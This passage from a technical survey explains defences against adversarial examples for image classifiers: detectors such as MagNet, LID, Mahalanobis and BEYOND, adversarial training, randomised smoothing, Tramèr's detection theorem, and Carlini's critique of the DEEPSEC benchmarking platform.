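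That figure is roughly what picking one of the eight autoencoders at random would give. An example computed against one autoencoder almost always worked when MagNet picked the same one, but left accuracy at about 92.5 per cent when it picked any of the other seven. Expected accuracy is therefore about seven eighths of 92.5, or 81 per cent. Meng and Chen accept that a determined attacker would look for examples that fool all eight autoencoders, but they did not test such an attack.

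MagNet's performance also depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less effective against attacks that keep the perturbation's ℓ1 norm small, even when the attacker did not know about the defence.

### Distance from clean data

Other detectors look at where an image lies in relation to clean ones. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours, r₁ to r_k, to calculate

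LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹.

This estimates the number of dimensions of the data around x from how fast the number of points grows with distance from x. Faster growth means a higher dimension. If points are spread evenly, doubling the radius of a circle on a flat surface takes in four times as many points, and doubling the radius of a sphere in three-dimensional space takes in eight times as many.

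Clean images probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has values. An attacker can change every value, so the perturbation tends to push the image off this surface, to a point where its neighbours are all about equally far away. The formula gives 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for four at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.

The detector computes this number at every layer of the classifier, usually from 100 clean images. It then learns from clean, noisy and adversarial examples which values suggest an adversarial input. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.99 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.82 for FGSM. When its only adversarial training examples came from FGSM, it still reached an AUC of 0.93 on Carlini-Wagner.

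Ma and colleagues also tried an attack that lowered the dimensionality estimate while changing the label. The detector caught every example when it used all the layers, but this is weak evidence because the attack lowered the estimate at only one layer. The detector also has a serious gap. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found the measure ineffective against ordinary transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples computed on a different model.

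The Mahalanobis detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures the distance to the nearest class. Write h(x) for the activations of one layer, μ_c for their average over clean images of class c, and Σ for their covariance, which records how much they vary in each direction. The squared distance is

M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

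Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 2 units in one direction and 0.2 in another. An image 2 units from the class average in the first direction is one standard deviation away, while an image 1 unit away in the second is five standard deviations away. The second image is much more suspicious, even though its Euclidean distance from the average is smaller.

Before taking the final measurement, the detector moves the image a small step towards the nearest class, using the sign of the gradient as FGSM does. It then combines the distances from several layers into one score. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that classifying images by this distance worked at least as well as using the network's usual output. This supports the assumption for clean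 images but is weaker evidence for adversarial ones.

### BEYOND, the detector that ART added

The new detector in ART 1.19.0 was BEYOND, for PyTorch models, as NewReleases lists. It comes from He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, and compares an image with altered copies of itself instead of with other images:

1. It makes 50 copies of the image with changes such as rotation and different colours.
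2. A second network, trained without labels to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture, processes the image and its copies.
3. A classification layer on this network labels the copies. BEYOND counts how many get the label that the original classifier gave the image.
4. It also counts how many copies have a representation close to that of the image.
5. It flags the image if either count is below its threshold.

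Like feature squeezing, BEYOND needs only clean images to set its thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and an ε of 8/255, it detected between 83 and 93 per cent of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. On ImageNet, it detected 90 per cent of PGD examples but only 61 per cent of FGSM ones. The second network had only 68 per cent accuracy on clean ImageNet images, compared with 81 per cent for the classifier. The two must therefore often give different labels to clean images, so the label check probably has to be lenient.

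These attacks were oblivious too. He and colleagues argue that an informed attacker faces a conflict, because fooling the label check needs a large perturbation and fooling the similarity check needs a small one. They tested this with Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to evade detectors. With ε = 0.01, BEYOND and the classifier together kept 88.4 per cent robust accuracy, counting flagged images as successes for the defence. At 8/255, about three times as large, they kept 13.8 per cent. The conflict seems real for small perturbations, but it provides little protection at 8/255, the most common budget.

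The same paper shows that a detector can perform much worse in a new experiment than in the original one. It gives the local intrinsic dimensionality detector an AUC of 0.56, close to guessing, for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, where Ma and colleagues had reported 0.99. The networks differed, and the attack settings probably did too.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes existing detectors, including MagNet, feature squeezing and the Mahalanobis method, as heuristics that informed attackers routinely bypass.

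### Stateful detection

All the detectors above examine one image at a time. A stateful detector stores earlier queries and checks for runs of similar ones. It suits online services because score-based and decision-based attacks require sending many slightly different versions of the same image.

The service stores a compact fingerprint of each query, either separately for each account or in one pool for all users. When a new query arrives, the service finds the closest stored fingerprints and raises an alarm if several are too close. The fingerprint must stay almost the same when an attacker adds a small perturbation but differ between two unrelated photographs.

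In published tests, stateful detectors have generally caught standard query attacks early, often long before the attack had a usable adversarial example. Attackers who know about the detector have done much better. They can rotate or crop their queries, take larger steps between them, or spread them over many accounts if the service tracks each account separately. Stateful detection also can't stop a transfer attack that sends only one query. Legitimate users can cause false alarms, for example by uploading nearly identical photographs or frames from a video.

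| Detector | What it measures | Adversarial examples needed for training | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | change in prediction after simplifying the image | no | one more prediction per squeezer |
| MagNet | reconstruction error and change in prediction | no | autoencoders and another prediction |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | pattern of distances to clean neighbours | yes | distances at every layer |
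| Mahalanobis | distance to the nearest class | yes, to weight the layers | distances and a gradient per layer |
| BEYOND | agreement with 50 altered copies | no | 51 images through a second network |
| Stateful detection | distance to earlier queries | no | storing and searching queries |

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are adversarial. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It catches 95 of the attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 images. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 per cent, are correct.

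If p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, the share of alarms that are right is

TPR · p / [ TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) ],

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When p is tiny, the false-positive rate matters far more than the true-positive rate. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would barely change the result, while a lower false-positive rate changes it greatly:

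| False-positive rate | False alarms per million images | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The table is generous, because it assumes that the detector still catches 95 per cent of attacks at stricter thresholds.

Xu and colleagues note that most real inputs are benign, so a detector with high overall accuracy can still be useless for security if it raises too many false alarms. Yet they, like He and colleagues, chose a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the worst in the table. Typical experiments are also too small to measure the rates in the bottom rows. The feature-squeezing test on CIFAR-10 held out only about 550 clean images, so a single false alarm would give a rate of 0.18 per cent. AUC doesn't show whether false alarms would make a detector useless, because it doesn't depend on how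 common attacks are.

Operators can tolerate many false alarms if each one causes little inconvenience, for example if the service only asks the user for another photo. They can also count alarms by account, which makes an attacker easy to distinguish from a legitimate user even though no single alarm is convincing. If a detector flags 20 per cent of an attacker's queries and 1 per cent of everyone else's, an attacker who sends 9,000 queries triggers about 1,800 alarms, while a legitimate user who sends as many triggers about 90.

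### Adversarial training

Model hardening avoids alarms altogether. Adversarial training, the main method, trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximise J_θ(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where θ stands for the model's weights and the average is over the training images. The inner problem is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer one is ordinary training on the result. For each batch, the computer does the following:

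1. It starts each perturbation at a random point within the budget.
2. It runs K steps of PGD on the images with the current weights.
3. It updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The attack has to run again for every batch, because the weights keep changing. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and the weight update takes about the same again. With K PGD steps per batch, training therefore takes about K + 1 times as long as ordinary training. With K = 7, a run that would have taken 10 hours takes about 80.

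Using FGSM instead, with K = 1, only doubles the computation. However, the model may learn a loss so curved that one large step misses the adversarial region, as in the one-pixel example, while PGD still finds it. The model then appears robust under FGSM but has almost no robustness under PGD.

Adversarial training helps mainly against perturbations no larger than those used in training. Xu and colleagues tested an MNIST model trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 and found that its accuracy was only 14.84 per cent at ε = 0.4.

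**TRADES**, a variant from 2019, separates accuracy from stability. It minimises

J(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( g(x) ‖ g(x + δ) ),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image, and the second penalises any change in the prediction near it. Suppose a model with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 1, the total is 0.33. With β = 6, it is 1.46, and more than 90 per cent of it comes from the second term. A larger β therefore usually buys robustness at the expense of clean accuracy.

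**Ensemble adversarial training** takes some of its adversarial examples from other models whose weights stay fixed. These examples can be computed in advance, and the model being trained can't weaken them by distorting its own gradients. The method mainly improves resistance to transfer attacks. A white-box attacker can still compute gradients on the finished model and may break it easily.

**More data** also helps, because a model can become very robust on its training images and much less so on new ones. Researchers have added photographs from outside the standard training set, as well as artificial images from generative models. He and colleagues tested four such CIFAR-10 models, which Rebuffi, Gowal and their colleagues had trained in 2020 and 2021, under AutoAttack:

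| Model | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi, smaller network | photographs | 92.23% | 66.20% |
| Gowal, 2020 | photographs | 91.10% | 64.70% |
| Gowal, 2021 | generated | 88.74% | 64.10% |
| Rebuffi, larger network | generated | 88.50% | 62.20% |

All four did better than Mądry and colleagues' earlier model on both measures. The figures date from 2022 and are no longer the state of the art.

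### The loss of clean accuracy

The best of these four models was less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network Xu and colleagues used in 2017, which reached 94.84 per cent. It was slightly more accurate than the small ResNet-18 that He and colleagues used as an undefended classifier, which reached 91.53 per cent. But it needed 254 million parameters to do so, many times more than a ResNet-18, so comparing accuracies alone understates the disadvantages of making a model robust.

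One explanation for the loss is that a classifier needs to be sensitive to small differences to tell similar classes apart, and this sensitivity also makes it vulnerable to small perturbations. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) illustrates this by replacing only a network's last layer, which usually multiplies the features by learned weights, with one that measures the distance to each class's average features. The modified network kept much more of its accuracy under small Auto-PGD perturbations, without adversarial training, but was worse at capturing fine differences between classes. This supports a trade-off in the last layer, but it doesn't show how much of the loss in adversarially trained models comes from that layer.

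### Robustness to one norm need not carry over

A model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 (about 0.031) is trained to classify images correctly when every value changes by a small amount. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can spend all of it on one value, a change about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit and larger than any in the training images. An ℓ2 perturbation is certain to fit inside the ℓ∞ budget only if its size is no more than 8/255.

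Robustness can even move in opposite directions, as in this example of two linear classifiers with 100 inputs. Classifier A gives one input a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Classifier B gives every input a weight of 0.1. Both give an image a score of 0.5, and the label changes when the score crosses zero.

| Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
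| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | 5 |

Classifier A is ten times as robust as B to ℓ∞ attacks and a tenth as robust to ℓ1 attacks. Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours models like A, which depend on few inputs, while training against ℓ1 attacks favours models like B. A defender can train against attacks in several norms at once, but this takes more computation and usually leaves the model less robust in each norm than training for that norm alone.

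### Input transformations

Input transformations such as JPEG compression, smoothing and colour reduction fall between detection and hardening. They leave the model's weights unchanged, as detectors do, but like hardening they are meant to get every image labelled correctly instead of rejecting some. Liu and colleagues therefore group them with adversarial training as "complete defence". Transformations can also be used for detection, as in feature squeezing, which compares the model's predictions before and after the transformation.

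A transformation used as the only defence has to be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the picture. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues' undefended model misclassified every example from one targeted Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack. Reducing each colour channel from 256 levels to 32 raised accuracy on these examples to 40 per cent, with almost no loss on clean images. Reducing each channel to 16 levels raised accuracy on the adversarial examples to 84 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 94.84 to 93.11 per cent. A small median filter lowered clean accuracy to 89.29 per cent. Xu and colleagues did not consider colour reduction good enough to use alone, even against oblivious attacks.

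Informed attackers can usually include the transformation in their calculation. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't work through it directly. This is called gradient masking, and it is why JPEG compression often looks much better in oblivious tests than it is. An informed attacker can get around it by applying the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass. Diffusion purification is a more elaborate transformation that adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model. Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it takes a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies and can prove a limited amount of robustness.

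### What an operator gets from each

A detector works with an existing model and warns the operator about adversarial inputs. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects one. An online service can find and block the accounts behind suspicious images. The detector may also flag failed attempts, which gives the operator time to react before the attacker succeeds. A hardened model might resist the same attempts without alerting anyone.

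A system that uses a detector needs a way to handle the inputs the detector rejects. A photo service can ask for another picture, but a self-driving car can't stop interpreting the road whenever its detector flags an input. A hardened model always returns a label, so it fits more easily into a system that has no fallback.

Detectors can also reduce clean accuracy about as much as hardening does, although papers often don't count rejected clean images as a loss of accuracy. He and colleagues say BEYOND protects a classifier without compromising accuracy. If BEYOND rejects 5 per cent of clean images at random and the classifier is 91.53 per cent accurate, the system accepts and correctly labels only about 87 per cent of clean images. That is slightly lower than the clean accuracy of all four hardened models in the table.

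Detectors and hardened models also fail differently, which is a good reason to use both. An attacker who evades a detector reaches an ordinary classifier that a tiny perturbation can fool, while a hardened classifier still resists many attacks. When He et al. put the BEYOND detector in front of an adversarially trained model, robust accuracy under Orthogonal-PGD at 8/255 rose from 13.8 to 94.5 per cent. That is higher than any of the four hardened models' accuracy on clean images, which is possible only because a flagged attack counts as a success. The result therefore doesn't apply to an operator who has to process every image.

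## What can be proved about detection and hardening

A proof about a detector or hardened model can cover every perturbation within a budget, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas experiments cover only the attacks somebody ran.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

A detector has an advantage over a classifier because it doesn't have to know the right label. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that this advantage at most doubles the size of the perturbations that can be withstood, if computing time doesn't matter.

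Take a system that either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything scores zero. Such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects:

1. Run the system on the received image, x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
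2. If it rejects x̂, search for an image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of x′.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

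d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within ε of x, and its label must be correct too. A detector that is robust at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that is robust at 4/255. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects any image with a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If an attacked image passes this check, the point halfway between it and the clean original is within ε/2 of both, so all three have the same label. The detector also rejects clean images close to the decision boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

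The search in step 2 is an intractable optimisation problem for a deep network, so the theorem does not rule out a practical detector without a corresponding practical classifier. Tramèr doubts that extra computation at test time would help much, though this is not proved. With current methods, robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. For example, adversarial training can reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones.

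The theorem also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The four usual norms satisfy it, but the size of a sticker or patch, measured as the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not.

### Using the theorem to question detection claims

Papers on detectors rarely report robust accuracy in this sense, but their results usually imply a minimum for it:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false-positive rate − share of attacks missed − error rate on clean images.

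Tramèr calculated such figures for 14 published detectors and compared them with the best hardened classifiers he knew of at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. They included three of the detectors described in the previous section:

| Detector | Data and norm | ε | Implied robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
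| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, ℓ2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as if they held for every attack. The gaps therefore most likely arose because the tests were too weak. Carlini and Wagner had already found, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), that many detectors failed even against attackers who did not know about them. A later MNIST detector was claimed to be robust at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed to make changes that large could often replace the image with one of those.

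A claim can pass this check and still be wrong. At 8/255, BEYOND missed up to 17 per cent of oblivious attacks, flagged 5 per cent of clean images and protected a classifier with an error rate of about 8.5 per cent. These figures imply at least 69.5 per cent robust accuracy with detection. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, so BEYOND's figure passes the check. Orthogonal-PGD nevertheless reduced BEYOND's robust accuracy to 13.8 per cent.

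### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for each individual prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f is most likely to give to the noisy image. If that label has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

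R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the smoothed prediction. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works by finding the worst classifier f that is consistent with these probabilities. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues show that the probability of the original label falls most if f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. With two classes, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 lowers it from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 0.75. At size 0.64 the probability reaches 0.5, and beyond that the label can change.

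Any other classifier with the same pA does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design. No stronger guarantee is possible from pA and pB alone. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. In the three-input example from the section on white-box attacks, the input was 0.218 from the boundary. Under noise with σ = 0.5, it keeps its label with probability Φ(0.436), or about 0.67, and the formula returns 0.218.

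For a deep network, nobody can calculate pA exactly, so the defender has to run f on many noisy copies and use a cautious estimate. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident only that pA is above about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed 1.23 at that confidence level. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to only 1.91.

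More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. These were the ImageNet results that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019:

| σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least the stated radius.

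An ℓ2 radius gives little protection against the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 1.74, while a radius of 0.64 covers a change of only about 3/255 to every value. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, the same budget corresponds to an ℓ2 change of 12.2, four times the largest radius in the table. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes using other kinds of noise, and separate work that proves negative results about smoothing.

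### Certified and empirical accuracy side by side

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the two are comparable only for the same data, norm and budget. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Tramèr cites 39 per cent robust accuracy for the certified classifier and about 79 per cent under attack for the best adversarially trained one. The certified figure was 33 per cent at 8/255, while the adversarially trained model had 59 per cent under attack at the larger budget of 10/255.

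These figures date from 2020 and 2021, so the gap may have changed. They also come from different models, so the 40-point gap at 4/255 does not measure how loose the proof is. It may include a real difference in robustness between the models as well as robustness that nobody could prove. The attack on the adversarially trained model was Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, which may have missed some adversarial examples.

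Results for certified detectors closely match Tramèr's theorem. A classifier with 39 per cent certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 implies a detector with the same accuracy at 8/255, and the best practical certified detector he cites had 37 per cent. With both budgets doubled, the implied detector had 33 per cent and the practical one 32 per cent.

### The claim of provable detection

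Kaul and colleagues claim the first proof that adversarial perturbations always leave detectable traces. Their detector compares the features that a neural network computes from an image with a second description, which comes from rounding every pixel value up or down to a prime number according to a secret bit. With two decimal places, for example, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

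The detector finds the image's nearest clean neighbours twice, once using the network's features and once using the rounded pixels. It then computes the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two groups, which measures how much the distances within one group differ from those within the other. Kaul and colleagues expect an attack to change this measure because it should disturb the features much more than the rounded pixels.

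The main theorem gives a minimum difference, τ, between the clean and adversarial mismatches. This minimum is the largest of two calculated differences and zero. If it is zero, the theorem does not show that the mismatches differ. The result about reliable detection applies only if τ is positive and the detector estimates the mismatch to within τ/3.

Kaul and colleagues state that τ grows with the square of ε, but their formulas don't support this. For an attack that changes the label, the explicit lower bound on the adversarial mismatch is

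2θ(1 − θ) · (Δ − 2(s + 1) − D)²,

or zero if the expression in the large brackets is negative. Here Δ is the gap between the distances to the inner and outer neighbours of the clean image, θ is the share of neighbours in the outer group, D is the spread of the neighbours among the rounded pixels, and s is the most that the attack is assumed to move the features. Since s increases with ε, a larger perturbation makes this bound smaller.

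The bound is also too small to separate the two cases. Let r be the distance from the clean image to the furthest of its K neighbours among the network's features. Δ can't exceed r, and 2θ(1 − θ) can't exceed ½, so the lower bound for an adversarial image is at most r²/2. The paper's upper bound for a clean image is at least 4(1 − 1/K)r², which is 3.5r² for the eight neighbours used in the experiments. The two ranges therefore always overlap. They also overlap in the reverse comparison, where the clean mismatch is larger, so τ is zero whenever these explicit bounds are used.

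The assumptions are also hard to reconcile with a real attack. The proof assumes a limit on the average squared distance the features move, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. It also assumes that the attack leaves the image's nearest neighbours unchanged, but Kaul and colleagues explain their method by saying that adversarial images jump from their own class's cluster towards another, which would normally give them new neighbours.

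The theory covers only these nearest neighbours, but the detector in the experiments also uses a second, global set of reference points and a trained classifier that combines the results. With the nearest-neighbour features alone, detection accuracy ranged from 62.5 to 76.2 per cent across four attacks, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Kaul and colleagues call their adaptive attacks white-box, but the attacker knows everything except the secret bits and has to average over guesses.

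The proof does not cover how quickly an attacker could learn the bits by sending queries, or what an attacker could do after stealing them.

Tramèr's theorem gives another reason for caution. The detector caught 96.6 per cent of AutoAttack examples at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If it did as well against every possible perturbation, anyone with the secret bits could use it to build a classifier with more than 86 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, even after subtracting ten points for false alarms and ordinary errors. That is well above the 79 per cent in Tramèr's comparison. A claim limited to attackers without the bits avoids this conclusion but depends on keeping the bits secret.

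### Certificates in a deployed system

A smoothing certificate holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the noise level and the whole method, which no experiment could establish. It is also useful to an operator who has never seen the original image. If a received image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the original would have got the same label, although that label may still be wrong.

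This takes a lot of computation. A service that handles a million images a day and uses 1,000 noisy copies of each has to make a billion predictions a day. At 99.9 per cent confidence per image, up to about 1,000 of the million certificates could be wrong.

Attackers don't have to stay within an ℓ2 radius. Turning a patch of 20 × 20 pixels from black to white changes 1,200 values by 1 each, giving the change an ℓ2 size of 34.6. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many values by large amounts. If the service shrinks photographs before classifying them, the certificate applies to the smaller version, but the attacker controls the original. A certificate about inputs also doesn't protect against an attacker who can tamper with the training data or replace the model file.

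## Grids that test many attacks against many defences

Most published defences come with no proof of robustness, so researchers have to test them with attacks. A toolkit with many attacks and many defences makes it easy to try every combination and put the results in a grid, with a row for each attack and a column for each defence. Each cell shows the robust accuracy of one defence under one attack or, for a detector, how well it recognised that attack's examples.

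Results from separate papers are hard to compare because people who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, images, network and budget for their own test. In a grid, all of these can be the same for every defence.

These grids can take a lot of computation. A grid of 16 attacks and 13 defences has 208 cells, so running every attack against every defended model requires 208 sets of adversarial examples. Only 16 sets are needed if each attack runs once against an undefended model and all 13 defences receive the same examples, but this tests the defences only against examples made for the undefended model.

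### DEEPSEC

*DEEPSEC*, a platform by Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), includes eight untargeted attacks, eight targeted attacks and 13 defences, according to the project's web page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*. It rates attacks on ten measures, which cover success, how visible the change to the image is, whether the attack survives blurring and compression, and computing time. Another five measures assess how much a defence changes the model's ordinary behaviour. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images per attack.

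The paper concluded that larger perturbations are not necessarily easier to detect. This fits Xu and colleagues' results for feature squeezing, which missed most FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 even though FGSM perturbations are usually larger than Carlini-Wagner ones. The paper also concluded that combining several defences did not improve protection overall, but did raise the lower bound on what the individual defences achieved.

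Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that readers should disregard most of DEEPSEC's results. Carlini also presented the critique as a poster at the IEEE security conference that published DEEPSEC.

### Attacks on the wrong model

Carlini's most serious objection is that Ling and colleagues never ran the attacks against the defences. In the instructions they published with their code, the user trains an ordinary model, computes adversarial examples against it and saves them, then prepares the defended models and tests them on the saved examples.

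In the HEART tutorial, the hardened model's apparent improvement disappeared completely when the attack ran on that model itself.

The DEEPSEC paper described its tests as "non-adaptive and white-box". A test can be both if, for example, it runs ordinary PGD using the defended model's gradients, without changing PGD to suit the defence. But DEEPSEC's attacks never used the defended models' gradients. Carlini therefore classes them as transfer attacks that send no queries, which are about the weakest attacks a defence could face.

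This objection would hold even if the code had no errors. But Carlini accepts that DEEPSEC's results may still provide some information about how well adversarial examples transfer from undefended to defended models.

### Errors in the code

Carlini also examined four of the attacks and found that all of them did worse than they should have. These are the success rates on undefended MNIST models:

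| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own code, run on DEEPSEC's model |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | earlier research |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | earlier research |
| JSMA, which changes only a few pixels | 76% | 95% | the version in CleverHans |

The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because both versions attacked the same model. The figures from earlier research may come from different networks, which could explain part of the gap. But 30.4 per cent still looks low, since Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified most digits under FGSM at a smaller ε.

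Carlini checked only one defence, PGD adversarial training, and lists three mistakes in DEEPSEC's implementation. DEEPSEC used a small network, although the method needs a large one. It trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. It also mixed clean images into the training, as ART's basic trainer does by default, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method uses only adversarial images. Carlini suggests that these differences may explain why DEEPSEC rated a simpler form of adversarial training above PGD training, contrary to earlier results.

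Weak attacks make every defence look better, while bad training makes a defence look worse than it is, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct the grid. Carlini did not review the code of the other 12 defences, and the critique does not show whether the other 12 attacks are correct.

### Random variation

DEEPSEC reported no error bars. Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. FGSM involves no randomness, and choosing a different 1,000 images would account for a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so most of the variation probably came from retraining the model.

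With that much variation, the rates of two attacks run once each would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. PGD and the basic iterative method differ by 6.8 points in the table above. Their rates may vary less than FGSM's, but readers can't tell from a grid without error bars.

Large grids make the problem worse because people tend to look for the best cell. If 13 defences were equally good and their results varied independently with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the highest result would on average be about 11 points above the true figure.

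### Averages and worst cases

DEEPSEC summarised each defence by its average result across all the attacks. The invented grid below shows how such an average can mislead. The figures are robust accuracy at the same ε, and the first three attacks all use the cross-entropy loss.

| Attack | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88% | 60% |
| PGD | 85% | 50% |
| PGD with momentum | 86% | 52% |
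| Transfer | 81% | 71% |
| Auto-PGD with the DLR loss | 5% | 47% |
| Average | 69% | 56% |
| Worst case | 5% | 47% |

Defence A's average is 13 points higher, but the last attack defeats it almost every time. Attackers don't choose their methods at random, so the worst case is the relevant measure of security.

The average also depends on which attacks the toolkit contains. Adding two more attacks that use the cross-entropy loss, each leaving Defence A at 86 per cent, would raise its average from 69 to 74 per cent even though the defence had not changed. Adding an attack can only lower the worst case or leave it unchanged.

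In a real example from Croce and Hein's measurements, Pang and colleagues' model has an average accuracy of 44.7 per cent under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, against 44.5 per cent for Mądry and colleagues' model. Pang and colleagues' model ranks higher even though the DLR attack broke it on every image.

Even the lowest figure in a column can slightly overstate a defence's robustness. Suppose the invented grid used 100 images. Defence B classifies 47 of them correctly under Auto-PGD, but if ordinary PGD causes errors on three of those 47, it classifies only 44 correctly under both attacks. An attacker can try several methods on each image, so a grid should also report the share of images that each defence classifies correctly under every attack tested.

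In DEEPSEC's grid, the simpler form of adversarial training had the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10. But Carlini cites attacks from earlier work that left this form less accurate than PGD training under every norm.

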